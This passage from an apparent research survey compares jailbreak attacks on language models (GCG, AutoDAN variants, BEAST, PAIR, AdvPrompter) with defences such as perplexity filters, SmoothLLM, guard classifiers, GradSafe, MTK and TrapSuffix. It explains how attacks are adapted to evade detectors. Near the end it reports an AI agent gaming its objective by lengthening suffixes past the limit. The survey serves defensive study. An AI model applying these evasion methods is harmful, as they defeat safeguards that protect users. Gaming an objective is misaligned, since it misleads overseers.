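The ranges cover two to four target models. COLD-Attack is fast because it skips the exact tests that take most of the time in GCG and AutoDAN-Zhu. Its time is for a batch of eight suffixes, while GCG's is for one. According to *AdvPrompter*, AutoDAN-Zhu runs the target on about 40 times as many candidates per token as AdvPrompter's search.

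The ranking of the attacks by speed is more reliable than the measured times. Wang and colleagues also found AutoDAN-Zhu slower than GCG on Llama 2, at 262 seconds against 234, but their AutoDAN-Zhu time is about one eightieth of the 353 minutes measured on the V100. Differences in hardware, number of suffixes and stopping rules could account for some of this gap.

Time per request also leaves out training. ASETF took 105 seconds per request on Llama 2, after its developers had trained the translator on eight A100s, a newer Nvidia processor. AdvPrompter writes suffixes almost instantly, but training it against a 7B model took about 16 hours on two A100s, which is worthwhile for thousands of requests but not for one. FLRT needs only a reference copy that takes little compute to train, and it took 15 minutes per request on an H100, which is newer still.

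Thompson and Sklar recommend that papers report the running time, the hardware and the number of tokens sent to and received from commercial models. Some attacks seem to need little compute only because the computation runs on another company's computers. They argue that if an attack requires $10 of commercial model use for each prompt, its developers should report that cost too.

### The same fluency limit for every attack

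Boreiko and colleagues tried to remove several of these differences at once. They defined a threat model (a statement of what an attacker may do) with the same fluency limit for every attack. They also counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, a measure of compute that doesn't depend on the hardware.

Their limit uses a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. The model is a table of counts from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. For neighbouring tokens a and b,

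P(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times a occurs

If "old" occurs a million times in the collection and "boat" follows it 500 times, the probability of "boat" after "old" is 1 in 2,000. The researchers add one to the count of every pair, so that an unseen pair doesn't have a probability of zero. They compute perplexity from these probabilities over each window of eight tokens, so that ordinary text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't dilute the effect of an unlikely passage.

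The result doesn't depend on the model under attack, so figures for Llama and Gemma are comparable. Anyone can also look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious. For example, successful GCG suffixes adapted to the limit on Llama 2 contained an unusually large share of pairs typical of Reddit.

The researchers set the limit at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. They modified five attacks to accept only candidates within this limit and tested them with 300 HarmBench requests on ten open models, all given Llama 2's system prompt. PRS combines a hand-written jailbreak with a suffix found by random token swaps. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies.

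| Attack | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit | Llama 2 7B, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% | 63% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% | 24% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 22% | 19% | 0% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Without adaptation, the perplexity limit stops nearly all PRS and GCG prompts, and the three attacks designed to be fluent appear strongest. When every attack can adapt, PRS and GCG return to the top, with PRS first and GCG second. So when a fluent attack beats GCG against a filter, part of the reason may be that nobody adapted GCG properly. GCG's second place is less secure than PRS's first, since GCG beat AutoDAN-Liu on only six of the ten models. PRS also had the highest success rate for a given amount of compute.

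There is still a case for readable attacks. A limit of 38,276 is very loose, and a bigram model scores only pairs of neighbouring tokens, not whether the whole sentence makes sense. PRS's success also comes partly from its hand-written text. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. They did not test AutoDAN-Zhu, COLD-Attack or FLRT, which might do comparatively well under a strict limit. The bigram counts also come from mostly English text, and the limit rejected 29% of the requests when they were translated into German and 69% when they were translated into Finnish.

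Perplexity limits based on the target model itself also increase the compute an attack needs. On 50 requests to Llama 2, PRS succeeded 62% of the time under both the bigram limit and a windowed limit that used Llama 2's own perplexity. The windowed limit took about 4.5 times as much compute, because checking each candidate required running Llama 2. Evaluators with a small compute budget could mistake the effect of this extra compute for robustness.

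## Defences when the attack reads like ordinary text

Every defence relies on some property that distinguishes attacks from ordinary messages. A GCG suffix contains surprising tokens, tends to stop working when a few characters change, and forms a single block after a plainly worded request. Readable prompts are designed to avoid surprising tokens, but whether they share the other two properties depends on how the attacker made them. Some defences built against gibberish therefore fail completely against readable text, while others should work about as well as before.

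False alarms matter as much as missed attacks, because nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 2% of harmless messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 100 attacks and 1,998 harmless messages, so only about one flag in 21 is correct.

When tests of defences include a readable attack, it is usually AutoDAN-Liu, the genetic algorithm that starts from a hand-written jailbreak. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 100 harmful requests. The table shows how often it succeeded against each defence, and the average delay each defence added across all the attacks in the study.

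| Defence | What it examines | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61% | 29% | 49% | – |
| Perplexity filter | How surprising the prompt is | 61% | 29% | 49% | 0.1 s |
| SmoothLLM | Replies to scrambled copies | 60% | 7% | 46% | 38.8 s |
| GradSafe | The gradient the prompt produces | 61% | 6% | 49% | 2.4 s |
| Gradient Cuff | How sharply refusal varies near the prompt | 27% | 0% | 0% | 34.4 s |
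| Llama Guard | Meaning of the prompt | 38% | 23% | 33% | 0.4 s |
| Llama Guard | Meaning of the reply | 32% | 24% | 26% | 0.4 s |
| WildGuard | Meaning of the prompt | 1% | 4% | 0% | 2.3 s |
| WildGuard | Meaning of the reply | 1% | 4% | 0% | 2.2 s |

### Perplexity filters

The perplexity filter made no difference to AutoDAN-Liu on any of the three models, although it reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 71% to 9%. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that a perplexity filter let through every AutoDAN-Liu prompt, compared with 62% of GCG prompts.

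Filtering is also impractical for chatbot companies when the attack is AutoDAN-Zhu, which generates prompts using gradients. Zhu and colleagues found that a filter would have to flag more than 90% of normal prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (August 2026) audited six defences against what they call semantic jailbreaks, such as role-play and invented personas. They tested 100 prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the prompts came from a gradient search. The perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

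The number of records makes this result look stronger than it is, because each prompt appears 30 times, once for each combination of six models and five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues also defined a semantic jailbreak as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so a perplexity detector could be expected to catch few of them. The audit confirms Alon and Kamfonas's 2023 finding that human-written jailbreaks get past perplexity filters, but it provides no evidence about jailbreaks generated by gradient-based optimisation.

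A filter could also flag text that is too predictable. AutoDAN-Zhu's suffixes for Vicuna and BEAST's prompts were both more predictable than most ordinary messages, so a minimum perplexity might catch many existing attacks while wrongly flagging relatively few harmless messages. An attacker who knew about the minimum could easily avoid it, though, by aiming for ordinary perplexity instead of the lowest possible.

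### Scrambling and rewording

SmoothLLM relies on the fragility of gibberish. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, gets a reply to every copy and goes with the majority. If a jailbreak survives the changes with probability p, the chance that most of N copies succeed is

Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k), summed over all k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies from N. With ten copies, a fragile jailbreak that survives 20% of the time wins the vote in 0.6% of cases. One that survives 90% of the time wins in 99.8%. Voting therefore makes a weak jailbreak weaker and a sturdy one slightly stronger.

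Readable prompts withstand SmoothLLM's random character changes better than GCG's strings do, because a model can still understand a sentence with typos. In tests by Du and colleagues on Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 2%, but AutoDAN-Liu's only from 49% to 46%. On Llama 3, however, AutoDAN-Liu's success rate fell from 29% to 7%. Perhaps its prompts only just overcame that model's refusal training, so small changes were enough to make the model refuse again.

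In the audit, which used ten copies with 10% of characters swapped, average attack success rose from 13.3% to 15.2%. On Microsoft's Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts the surface patterns on which a weakly aligned model's refusals depend. They may be right, but they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for the number, and chance alone would produce about one p-value as low as 0.03.

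Rewording a prompt changes its exact tokens but keeps its meaning, so it should stop gibberish attacks but not jailbreaks that work through their meaning. The audit's results for hand-written prompts are consistent with this. When Pratap and colleagues reworded each prompt seven times and took a majority vote on the replies, the average attack success rate was 16.0%, no lower than without the defence.

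ASETF's prompts, which a trained translation model writes from optimised vectors, were less robust. When ChatGPT paraphrased them first, their success rate on Llama 2 fell from 74% to 37%. The attack may have depended on the prompts' precise wording, in which case they work partly like GCG suffixes despite being more fluent. ChatGPT may also have toned down the harmful requests while rewording them, and these figures aren't enough to tell the two effects apart.

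Zhu and colleagues left paraphrasing and SmoothLLM for future work on AutoDAN-Zhu.

Another variant hides 30% of the tokens and has the model fill the gaps before it answers. In the audit, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on IBM's Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt is to restore the role-play.

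### Deleting the end of the prompt

Erase-and-Check uses the position of the adversarial text and ignores how it reads. It deletes one token from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the prompt is a harmful request followed by an adversarial suffix no longer than the limit, one of the versions is the request alone. The defence therefore detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects the requests on their own.

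Deleting tokens from the prompt had no effect in the audit. The average attack success rate stayed at 13.2% whether the defence deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the tokens. A role-play prompt spreads the attack over its whole length, so deleting tokens never leaves a plain harmful request behind.

Suffixes from AutoDAN-Zhu and LARGO, by contrast, follow an intact request, so the guarantee should apply to them however fluent they are. Attackers can avoid the guarantee by placing the generated text before the request, as AutoDAN-Zhu allows, or by rewording the request, as COLD-Attack and the Adversarial Prompt Translator do.

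The defence takes a lot of compute, because covering a 50-token suffix requires 51 runs of the filter. Each run could also raise a false alarm. For example, "How do I kill time on a boat?" is harmless, but the filter may flag one of its shortened versions, "How do I kill".

### Classifiers that read the prompt

Readable text may reveal what the attacker wants, which can help a classifier that judges meaning detect the attack. Zhu and colleagues could observe this when they sent their prompts to GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which had separate built-in filters for prompts and replies.

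| Share of prompts that | GCG | Penalised GCG | AutoDAN-Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the prompt filter | 90.0% | 85.6% | 79.4% |
| Also jailbroke GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 12.2% | 66.1% |
| Also got the reply past the reply filter | 12.8% | 9.4% | 58.9% |

The prompt filter stopped 20.6% of AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts and 10.0% of GCG's. Penalised GCG fell in between, so the proportion stopped rose with readability. AutoDAN-Zhu's text may have added clues about the harmful purpose, or GCG's gibberish may have made the request harder for the filter to recognise. Zhu and colleagues don't report what share of plain requests the filter stopped, which would settle this. The advantage to the defender was small, and AutoDAN-Zhu still succeeded more than four times as often as GCG after both filters.

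The reply filter stopped about 11% of the replies that AutoDAN-Zhu had obtained from GPT-3.5, and under 2% of those from GPT-4. These figures probably understate the filter's accuracy. The grader counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, so some of the replies it counted were harmless, and a filter should let those through.

These filters date from 2023, and newer classifiers do much better on readable prompts. In tests by Du and colleagues, WildGuard, an open moderation model, held AutoDAN-Liu's success rate to 4% or less on all three models. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, stopped only some of the attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues, who targeted Llama 3 8B, measured the share of prompts that each classifier let through, regardless of how the target model replied.

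| Classifier reading the prompt | GCG | AutoDAN-Liu | DrAttack | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 38% | 47% | 84% | 99.8% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 50% | 96.2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 1% | 36% | 72.7% |
| SelfGrader | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama Guard let through slightly more readable prompts than gibberish ones, although the gap is small enough to be chance. Azure's filter did the reverse. For the other three classifiers, readability made almost no difference, but stating the request did. DrAttack, which conceals the request within a single prompt, and ActorAttack, which spreads it over a conversation, both got past WildGuard far more often than prompts that stated it.

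Without defences, Llama 3 complied with only 2% of the AutoDAN-Liu prompts in this experiment, so the results measure detection more than harm prevented. When WildGuard screened the replies to these prompts, it let through 99%, but nearly all of those were refusals and did not need blocking.

Checking the reply helps against readable attacks because a successful jailbreak has to produce harmful content, however natural the prompt, and the classifier can examine that content directly. The service must either hold back the text until the check is complete or interrupt a reply that has already begun.

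### The cost of a sensitive-sounding question

A classifier that responds to alarming subjects will also block harmless questions about them. SelfGrader, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues designed, tries to avoid this by asking a model two questions. How malicious is this prompt on a scale from 0 to 100, and how benign is it? It doesn't wait for a written answer. It takes the probabilities the model gives to the numbers, calculates an average for each question, and combines the two:

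score = ½ · malicious + ½ · (100 − benign)

Suppose someone asks how to sink a model boat, and the language model rates the question 60 for malice and 80 for benignness. The combined score is 40, which is below the limit of 50, so the prompt passes. The malice score alone would have blocked it.

On four collections of harmless prompts, SelfGrader's average false alarm rate was 1.9%. Removing the question about benignness raised that rate to 29.3% and reduced the share of attacks that got through only from 2.5% to 1.2%. These rates depend on worked examples in the instructions, which show the model how to use the scale. When the researchers removed the examples, 70% of attacks got through.

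Other detectors have more trouble with harmless questions that sound harmful, such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to look for harmful intent, flagged 4% of ordinary prompts but 55% of these questions. When the researchers added such questions to SelfDefend's training data, the rate fell to 26%. A low false alarm rate on ordinary prompts can therefore hide a serious problem for nurses, novelists and anyone else who regularly asks about unpleasant subjects.

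Some AI companies have trained their own classifiers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit one such system, Constitutional Classifiers, with covering a broad range of jailbreaks and handling sensitive-sounding questions well, but say it is expensive to train. They did not test it, so their comparison doesn't show how it performs on prompts from AutoDAN-Zhu or similar searches. The Azure results are direct evidence about a commercial safeguard, but one that is now three years old.

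### Gradients as an alarm

Defenders can use gradients too. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant opening, "Sure", and calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that opening more likely. For harmful requests, this gradient tends to point in a similar direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the new prompt's gradient, g, and a reference gradient averaged over known harmful prompts:

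score = cos(g, g_ref)

GradSafe's calculation does not depend on perplexity. Three research groups have tested it against an AutoDAN attack, which was AutoDAN-Liu in at least two cases. Their results agree closely, showing that GradSafe works on Llama models and fails on others. Du and colleagues found that it cut the attack's success rate from 29% to 6% on Llama 3 but made no difference on Qwen or Vicuna. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it let through only 5% of the prompts on Llama 3.

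Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GradSafe reached 0.98 on Llama 2 and 0.97 on Llama 3, but 0.43 on Mistral and 0.50 on Vicuna.

On Llama 3, GradSafe also detects readable prompts better than gibberish ones. It let through 78% of GCG prompts and 5% of AutoDAN-Liu's in the same experiment. AutoDAN-Liu's text may keep more of the usual signs of a harmful request, whereas a GCG suffix changes the model's internal processing in less familiar ways. If so, readability helps the defender, though only on some models.

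Choosing a threshold is also difficult. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe on 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. Its AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were written by a language model, but fell to 0.76 when they were replaced with 2,000 real ones. The threshold chosen on the artificial data flagged more than 90% of the real conversations. These jailbreaks were not made with gradients, but the problem of false alarms applies to any detector, because real users write long, emotional and untidy messages that a detector tuned on tidy examples may treat as suspicious.

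Gradient Cuff may owe its good results in the first table to the same problem, since a detector that rejects most messages will stop most attacks. It stopped every AutoDAN-Liu attack on Llama 3, yet Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.34 for it on that model, which means harmless prompts usually scored higher than attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found it raised many false alarms.

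### Following a prompt through the layers

Other monitors examine the model's internal state as it processes the prompt. The model is a stack of layers, each of which turns the prompt into a new list of numbers. Detectors that use a single layer, or the refusal direction, work only if jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts in that layer or along that direction.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues propose Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which tracks a prompt through every layer of the model. MTK keeps 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by distance from the new prompt and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A question about repairing a boat would have harmless prompts near the top of the list at every layer. A jailbreak might have 40 harmful prompts closer to it than any harmless one in the middle layers, then move towards the harmless prompts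 in the later layers, where the model begins to form a compliant response. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks.

MTK's AUROC on AutoDAN prompts, probably from AutoDAN-Liu, ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 across four models. The single-layer detectors were less consistent, and one of them, HSF, reached 0.72 on Mistral but 0.23 on Vicuna. MTK flagged 2% of the sensitive-sounding questions, compared with 32% for HSF. This comparison favours MTK, because 200 of its reference prompts came from the same collection as those questions.

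The researchers then attacked the detectors themselves. They added a term to GCG's loss that rewards a prompt for looking harmless to one particular detector:

L = (1 − λ) · L_target + λ · L_evasion

On Vicuna, four earlier detectors caught none of the resulting prompts, and an average of 88% of attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. For MTK, the figure was 13%. The prompts were gibberish because the loss had no readability term, but the result also matters for readable attacks, because AutoDAN-Zhu already sums two objectives for each token and could add a third for evading detection.

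MTK may also be easier to evade than this experiment suggests. Its ranks have no gradient, so the researchers had the search follow a substitute based on distances. But GCG needs gradients only to shortlist candidates, which it then tests exactly. An attacker who knows the reference prompts can use MTK's real score in that test, and Geisler and colleagues found that the right objective there mattered more than a good gradient. Several groups now work on getting past defences (LatentBreak is one example), so a defence's success against a fixed set of prompts is an optimistic estimate of how well it will last.

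### Intervening while the model replies

Some defences don't try to classify the prompt at all. They change the model's internal activity while it writes. *TERM*, by Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, introduces one that uses attention entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. The method measures this entropy over the prompt and again during the reply. If it stays higher during the reply, a control value C rises from 0 towards 1, and the method multiplies one layer's contribution by

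ω = 1 − β · C, but never less than −1

If β is 2 and C reaches 0.3, the layer's contribution shrinks to 40% of its normal size. If C reaches 0.8, ω is −0.6, so the contribution is partly reversed.

The table shows how often models resisted AutoDAN-Liu and how often they refused harmless questions on sensitive subjects. AdaSteer and InferAligner are earlier methods that push a model's internal state in directions calculated beforehand.

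| Method | Resisted: Llama 3.1 8B | Resisted: Qwen 2.5 7B | Resisted: Gemma 2 9B | Harmless questions refused (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 47% | 31% | 5.6%, 5.0%, 13.7% |
| InferAligner | 90% | 98% | 100% | 19.5%, 6.6%, 25.6% |
| AdaSteer | 100% | 98% | 95% | 2.1%, 8.9%, 7.2% |
| TERM | 99% | 99% | 84% | 1.4%, 0.6%, 6.8% |

All three methods work well against this readable attack, which is consistent with none of them depending on how the prompt looks. They differ mainly in how much they affect harmless users. TERM kept 94% of the model's normal writing speed.

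Harmless tasks can also spread a model's attention, so high entropy alone is not a sign of harm. When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt's own entropy, the method still resisted 94% of attacks but refused 78% of the harmless questions. They leave attacks designed to defeat TERM for future work.

Some models in the experiments resisted AutoDAN-Liu with ordinary refusal training and no added defence. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 9B resisted every prompt, and Qwen 3 14B resisted 97%, but Gemma 3 4B resisted only 12%. Adding TERM lowered Qwen 3 14B's resistance to 91%. AutoDAN-Liu builds on a well-known jailbreak, so developers may have trained the newer models on similar text. Their resistance may not extend to prompts that a gradient search writes from scratch.

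### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attack prompts to a model's training data and teaches the model to refuse them. Its success depends on how closely future attacks resemble those prompts. Three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks withstood GCG on most requests, but they withstood the readable prompts from Inpainting, the diffusion-based attack, on very few. Training a model on Inpainting's own prompts reduced that attack's success substantially. Inpainting doesn't use gradients, but its results suggest that developers have to train on readable prompts to protect against them.

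### Traps for the search

TrapSuffix, published in February 2026, uses training to interfere with the search. Du and colleagues chose 100 rare tokens as traps and fine-tuned a small number of additional weights, so that a search for a suffix would tend to pick them up. One part of the training compares an ordinary random suffix with a copy that contains a trap:

penalty = max(0, L_trap − L_ordinary + margin)

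L is the attacker's own loss, which GCG minimises. If L is 5.0 for the ordinary suffix and 4.9 for the copy with the trap, and the margin is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. Training continues until the copy with the trap has a loss lower by the full margin. A second term keeps the trap from causing a jailbreak. A third shapes the gradient so that trap tokens appear in the attacker's shortlist. A fourth trains the model to give a harmless reply without refusal phrases when a trap is present, so that an attack that checks only for such phrases stops too early.

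A few attacks still work, but their suffixes may contain trap tokens that the defender can recognise. Du and colleagues count attacks traced this way as defended. Their abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but the detailed results average about 1%. If traced attacks count as successes, 124 of 1,500 attempts succeed, or about 8%. The Transfer attack accounts for 91 of those 124.

Tracing can also flag ordinary prompts by mistake. The researchers set the threshold so that at least 80% of ordinary prompts would fall at or below it, and this gave a threshold of zero. A single trap token is therefore enough to flag a prompt, and up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could contain one.

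AutoDAN-Liu succeeded in 4 of 300 attempts (1.3%) on the defended models, compared with an average of 46% on the undefended ones. Much of this drop came from the fourth term. AutoDAN-Liu's search stops when the refusal phrases disappear, and on Qwen and Llama 3 every reply it accepted as a success was harmless. An attacker could counter this by having a language model grade the replies.

When Du and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence, they used only GCG on Qwen 2.5. It failed on all 25 requests, even when the attacker knew all the traps and avoided them. GCG readily picks rare tokens because its loss has no term for how common a token is, whereas AutoDAN-Zhu, a readable gradient attack, adds each token's log-probability to its score. If a trap has a probability of one in a million and a natural word one in ten, the trap scores 11.5 points lower on this term, and the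 attack objective would have to make up the whole difference before the search was likely to choose the trap.

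## What gradient-made readable prompts add to red-teaming

A developer can run AutoDAN-Zhu on its own model before release to look for weaknesses. Several other methods produce readable jailbreaks without gradients, usually in much less time, so AutoDAN-Zhu is worth the extra time only if it finds weaknesses that the others miss.

### Starting from a known jailbreak

AutoDAN-Liu, the genetic algorithm, evolves rewordings of a hand-written DAN prompt. It needs the probability the target model assigns to a compliant opening, so it can't attack a service that returns only text.

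Liu and colleagues measured how much the starting prompt matters. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the original DAN prompt succeeded 2% of the time. A simple version of the search reached 27% when it started from a plain instruction to answer every question, and 42% when it started from DAN. Better ways of rewording and recombining the prompts raised this to 61%. Most of the improvement over the original DAN prompt came from the search, but starting from a known jailbreak made the search much more successful. A developer who uses this method will mostly find new versions of public role-play jailbreaks.

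Liu and colleagues also argue that gradient attacks fit one model too closely. Their prompts, made for Vicuna, worked on 71% of requests to Guanaco, compared with 12% for GCG's. But GCG's suffixes are also gibberish, and AutoDAN-Zhu, which uses gradients to write readable text, transferred much better than GCG too. Readability therefore seems likelier than the absence of gradients to explain why Liu and colleagues' prompts transferred better.

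### Sampling likely tokens

BEAST writes a suffix from left to right, as AutoDAN-Zhu does. It keeps several partial suffixes, samples next tokens for each from the target's predictions, and retains the extensions that make the target most likely to begin its reply by complying. It needs the target's token probabilities but no gradients or known jailbreaks.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) gave each attack two minutes per request on one graphics processor (GPU).

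| Attack | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 7% | 43% | 0% |
| BEAST | 96% | 87% | 12% |
| PAIR | 56% | 62% | 6% |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 32% | 80% | 4% |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 24% | 82% | 0% |

These rates are generous because an attack counted as a success if any one of five replies contained no refusal phrase. The time limit also favours BEAST. AutoDAN-Zhu took over an hour per prompt on the same hardware, so the table shows its results when stopped early.

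A wider search makes BEAST succeed more often but makes its prompts less readable. In Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov's test, GPT-4o rated most of BEAST's prompts unreadable. A developer can use BEAST to find out quickly that a weakness exists, but may not be able to tell from the prompts what the weakness is.

Red-teamers can use the same search to look for faults other than jailbreaks. When Sadasivan and colleagues rewarded suffixes that made Vicuna's answers improbable, human raters found that its error rate on a set of tricky factual questions rose from 37% to 52%.

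### Letting another model do the persuading

PAIR needs only the target model's replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, instructed an attacker model to use logical argument, appeals to authority or role-play, and gave it examples of each. The attacker writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's verdict, and revises the prompt.

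PAIR, using at most 90 prompts per request, succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 73% to Gemini Pro and 48% to GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama 2, and 3% and 0% to two Claude models. The true rates are probably higher, because the judge missed 47% of successful jailbreaks when checked against human labels. GCG, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% to Llama 2.

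Chao and colleagues report that a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents. PAIR needs a few dozen queries, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. This difference matters less to a developer, who runs GCG on its own model instead of paying for requests to someone else's.

PAIR is well suited to testing whether familiar kinds of persuasion work on a model. It is less likely to produce something like LARGO's paragraph about a late parcel, because nothing in its instructions suggests that kind of text.

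### Training a generator in advance

AdvPrompter does most of its computation before the attack. It searches for suffixes that work on the target, trains a language model to write similar ones, and uses that model to improve the next search. Like BEAST, it needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients or a list of jailbreak tricks.

The generator takes each request as input, so it can tailor the suffix to that request. For the boat poem, the suffix might ask for the poem as part of a lecture on sailing. Red-teamers can use such suffixes to find which harmless-looking contexts weaken a model's refusals. On Llama 2, however, the standard version of the generator succeeded on only 1% of unseen requests with one attempt and 8% with ten. A version that first learned from suffixes for Vicuna 13B succeeded on 13% with one attempt and 46% with ten.

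### Learning which known tricks work

Red teams can now search through combinations of jailbreak tactics from large public collections. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) used a collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics, which allows more than eight trillion combinations of one request with two tactics. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picked combinations at random and had an attacker model turn each into a prompt.

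Adaptive Instruction Composition makes the choice with a contextual bandit, a small model that learns from each success and failure which combinations to try next. For each combination it considers, the bandit estimates an average reward μ and an uncertainty σ, then draws a score:

r ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

The bandit tries the combination with the highest draw. Suppose a well-tested way of asking for the boat poem has a μ of 0.6 and a σ of 0.05, and a barely tested one has a μ of 0.4 and a σ of 0.3. The second will have the higher draw about one time in four, so the bandit keeps exploring but mostly uses what works.

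On Llama 3 70B, random choice succeeded in 8.8% of 10,000 attempts. The bandit reached 15.5% when set to explore widely and 45.0% when set to concentrate on what had worked. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate on three models, but only the concentrated setting did so, and its prompts were more alike.

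Zymet and colleagues then tested the system on HarmBench, where it found a jailbreak for every request to Mistral 7B and 93.4% of requests to Llama 3 70B. Help Net Security points out that the system had up to 150 attempts per request. If all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would reach 93.4%.

The bandit needs only text replies, but a run of 10,000 attempts took 70 to 120 GPU-hours. Its results help show where models are vulnerable. As the concentrated bandit learned, it narrowed its range of requests but barely narrowed its range of tactics. Zymet and colleagues think this suggests that the models' safeguards depend more on the subject of a request than on the tactic. The bandit can't find tactics that are missing from its collection.

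| Method | Access to the target | Starting knowledge | Compute | Tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Zhu | Gradients | None | Minutes to hours per prompt | Settings and detailed instructions that weaken refusals |
| AutoDAN-Liu | Output probabilities | A hand-written jailbreak | About 12 minutes per prompt | New versions of known role-play |
| BEAST | Output probabilities | None | Seconds to minutes per prompt | Predictable but often odd text |
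| PAIR | Replies | Three persuasion strategies | Under a minute on an easy target | Weakness to persuasion |
| AdvPrompter | Output probabilities | None | Hours of training, then seconds | Settings that suit each request |
| Adaptive Instruction Composition | Replies | Thousands of known tactics | 70–120 GPU-hours per run | Subjects and tactics with weak coverage |

### What the gradient contributes

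Zhu and colleagues stress that AutoDAN-Zhu needs no known jailbreaks or strategies, which also makes it easy to adapt to a new task such as prompt leaking. This is an advantage over PAIR and Adaptive Instruction Composition, since people can't list tricks that nobody has discovered. But BEAST and AdvPrompter share this advantage, because it comes from searching with the target's own probabilities, which doesn't require gradients.

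A gradient adds a rough estimate of the effect of every token in the vocabulary at once. *AdvPrompter* tests how useful this estimate is by replacing AutoDAN-Zhu's gradient shortlist with suggestions from the trained generator. On Vicuna, the modified attack succeeded at least as often and ran about ten times faster. The paper concludes that token gradients are not crucial, especially for readable suffixes, because the need to make sense already rules out most tokens.

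Gradients may still be useful to a red team that wants a few prompts and has no trained generator. AdvPrompter's generator had trained for hours on what works against the target model, and that training replaced the information gradients would have provided. Before training, AdvPrompter's search produced worse suffixes than AutoDAN-Zhu, though it also tested far fewer candidates. FLRT's strong results without a gradient shortlist suggest that gradients aren't essential even without a trained generator.

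### AI agents that design attacks

Gradients matter more when the prompt can be gibberish. *Claudini* (2026) compares how well 33 attack methods, mostly white-box, force a model to output random tokens when each has the same compute budget. GCG's average loss was 4.43 and BEAST's was 13.58, where lower is better. BEAST considers only tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which is a disadvantage when the prompt doesn't have to be readable.

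The work mainly aimed to have AI agents design better algorithms. An agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the existing methods and their results, wrote a new variant, tested it and repeated the process. The best variants reached an average loss of 1.85. Against a safety classifier from OpenAI, attacks designed this way succeeded on up to 80% of harmful requests not used in the search, compared with 48% for the best existing method. They succeeded every time against a 70B model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in the material it processes. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

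The researchers were not aiming for readability, and they removed fluency terms from the existing methods to compare the optimisers alone. COLD-Attack, without its fluency term, came last, and AutoDAN-Zhu was not in the comparison. The results therefore show that agents can improve white-box search, but not that they can improve searches for readable prompts.

Researchers could give an agent a loss that includes readability, but they would have to watch for shortcuts. In one run, after its legitimate ideas stopped helping, the agent began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and searching for lucky random starts. If the loss included perplexity, repetitive nonsense would be another obvious shortcut.

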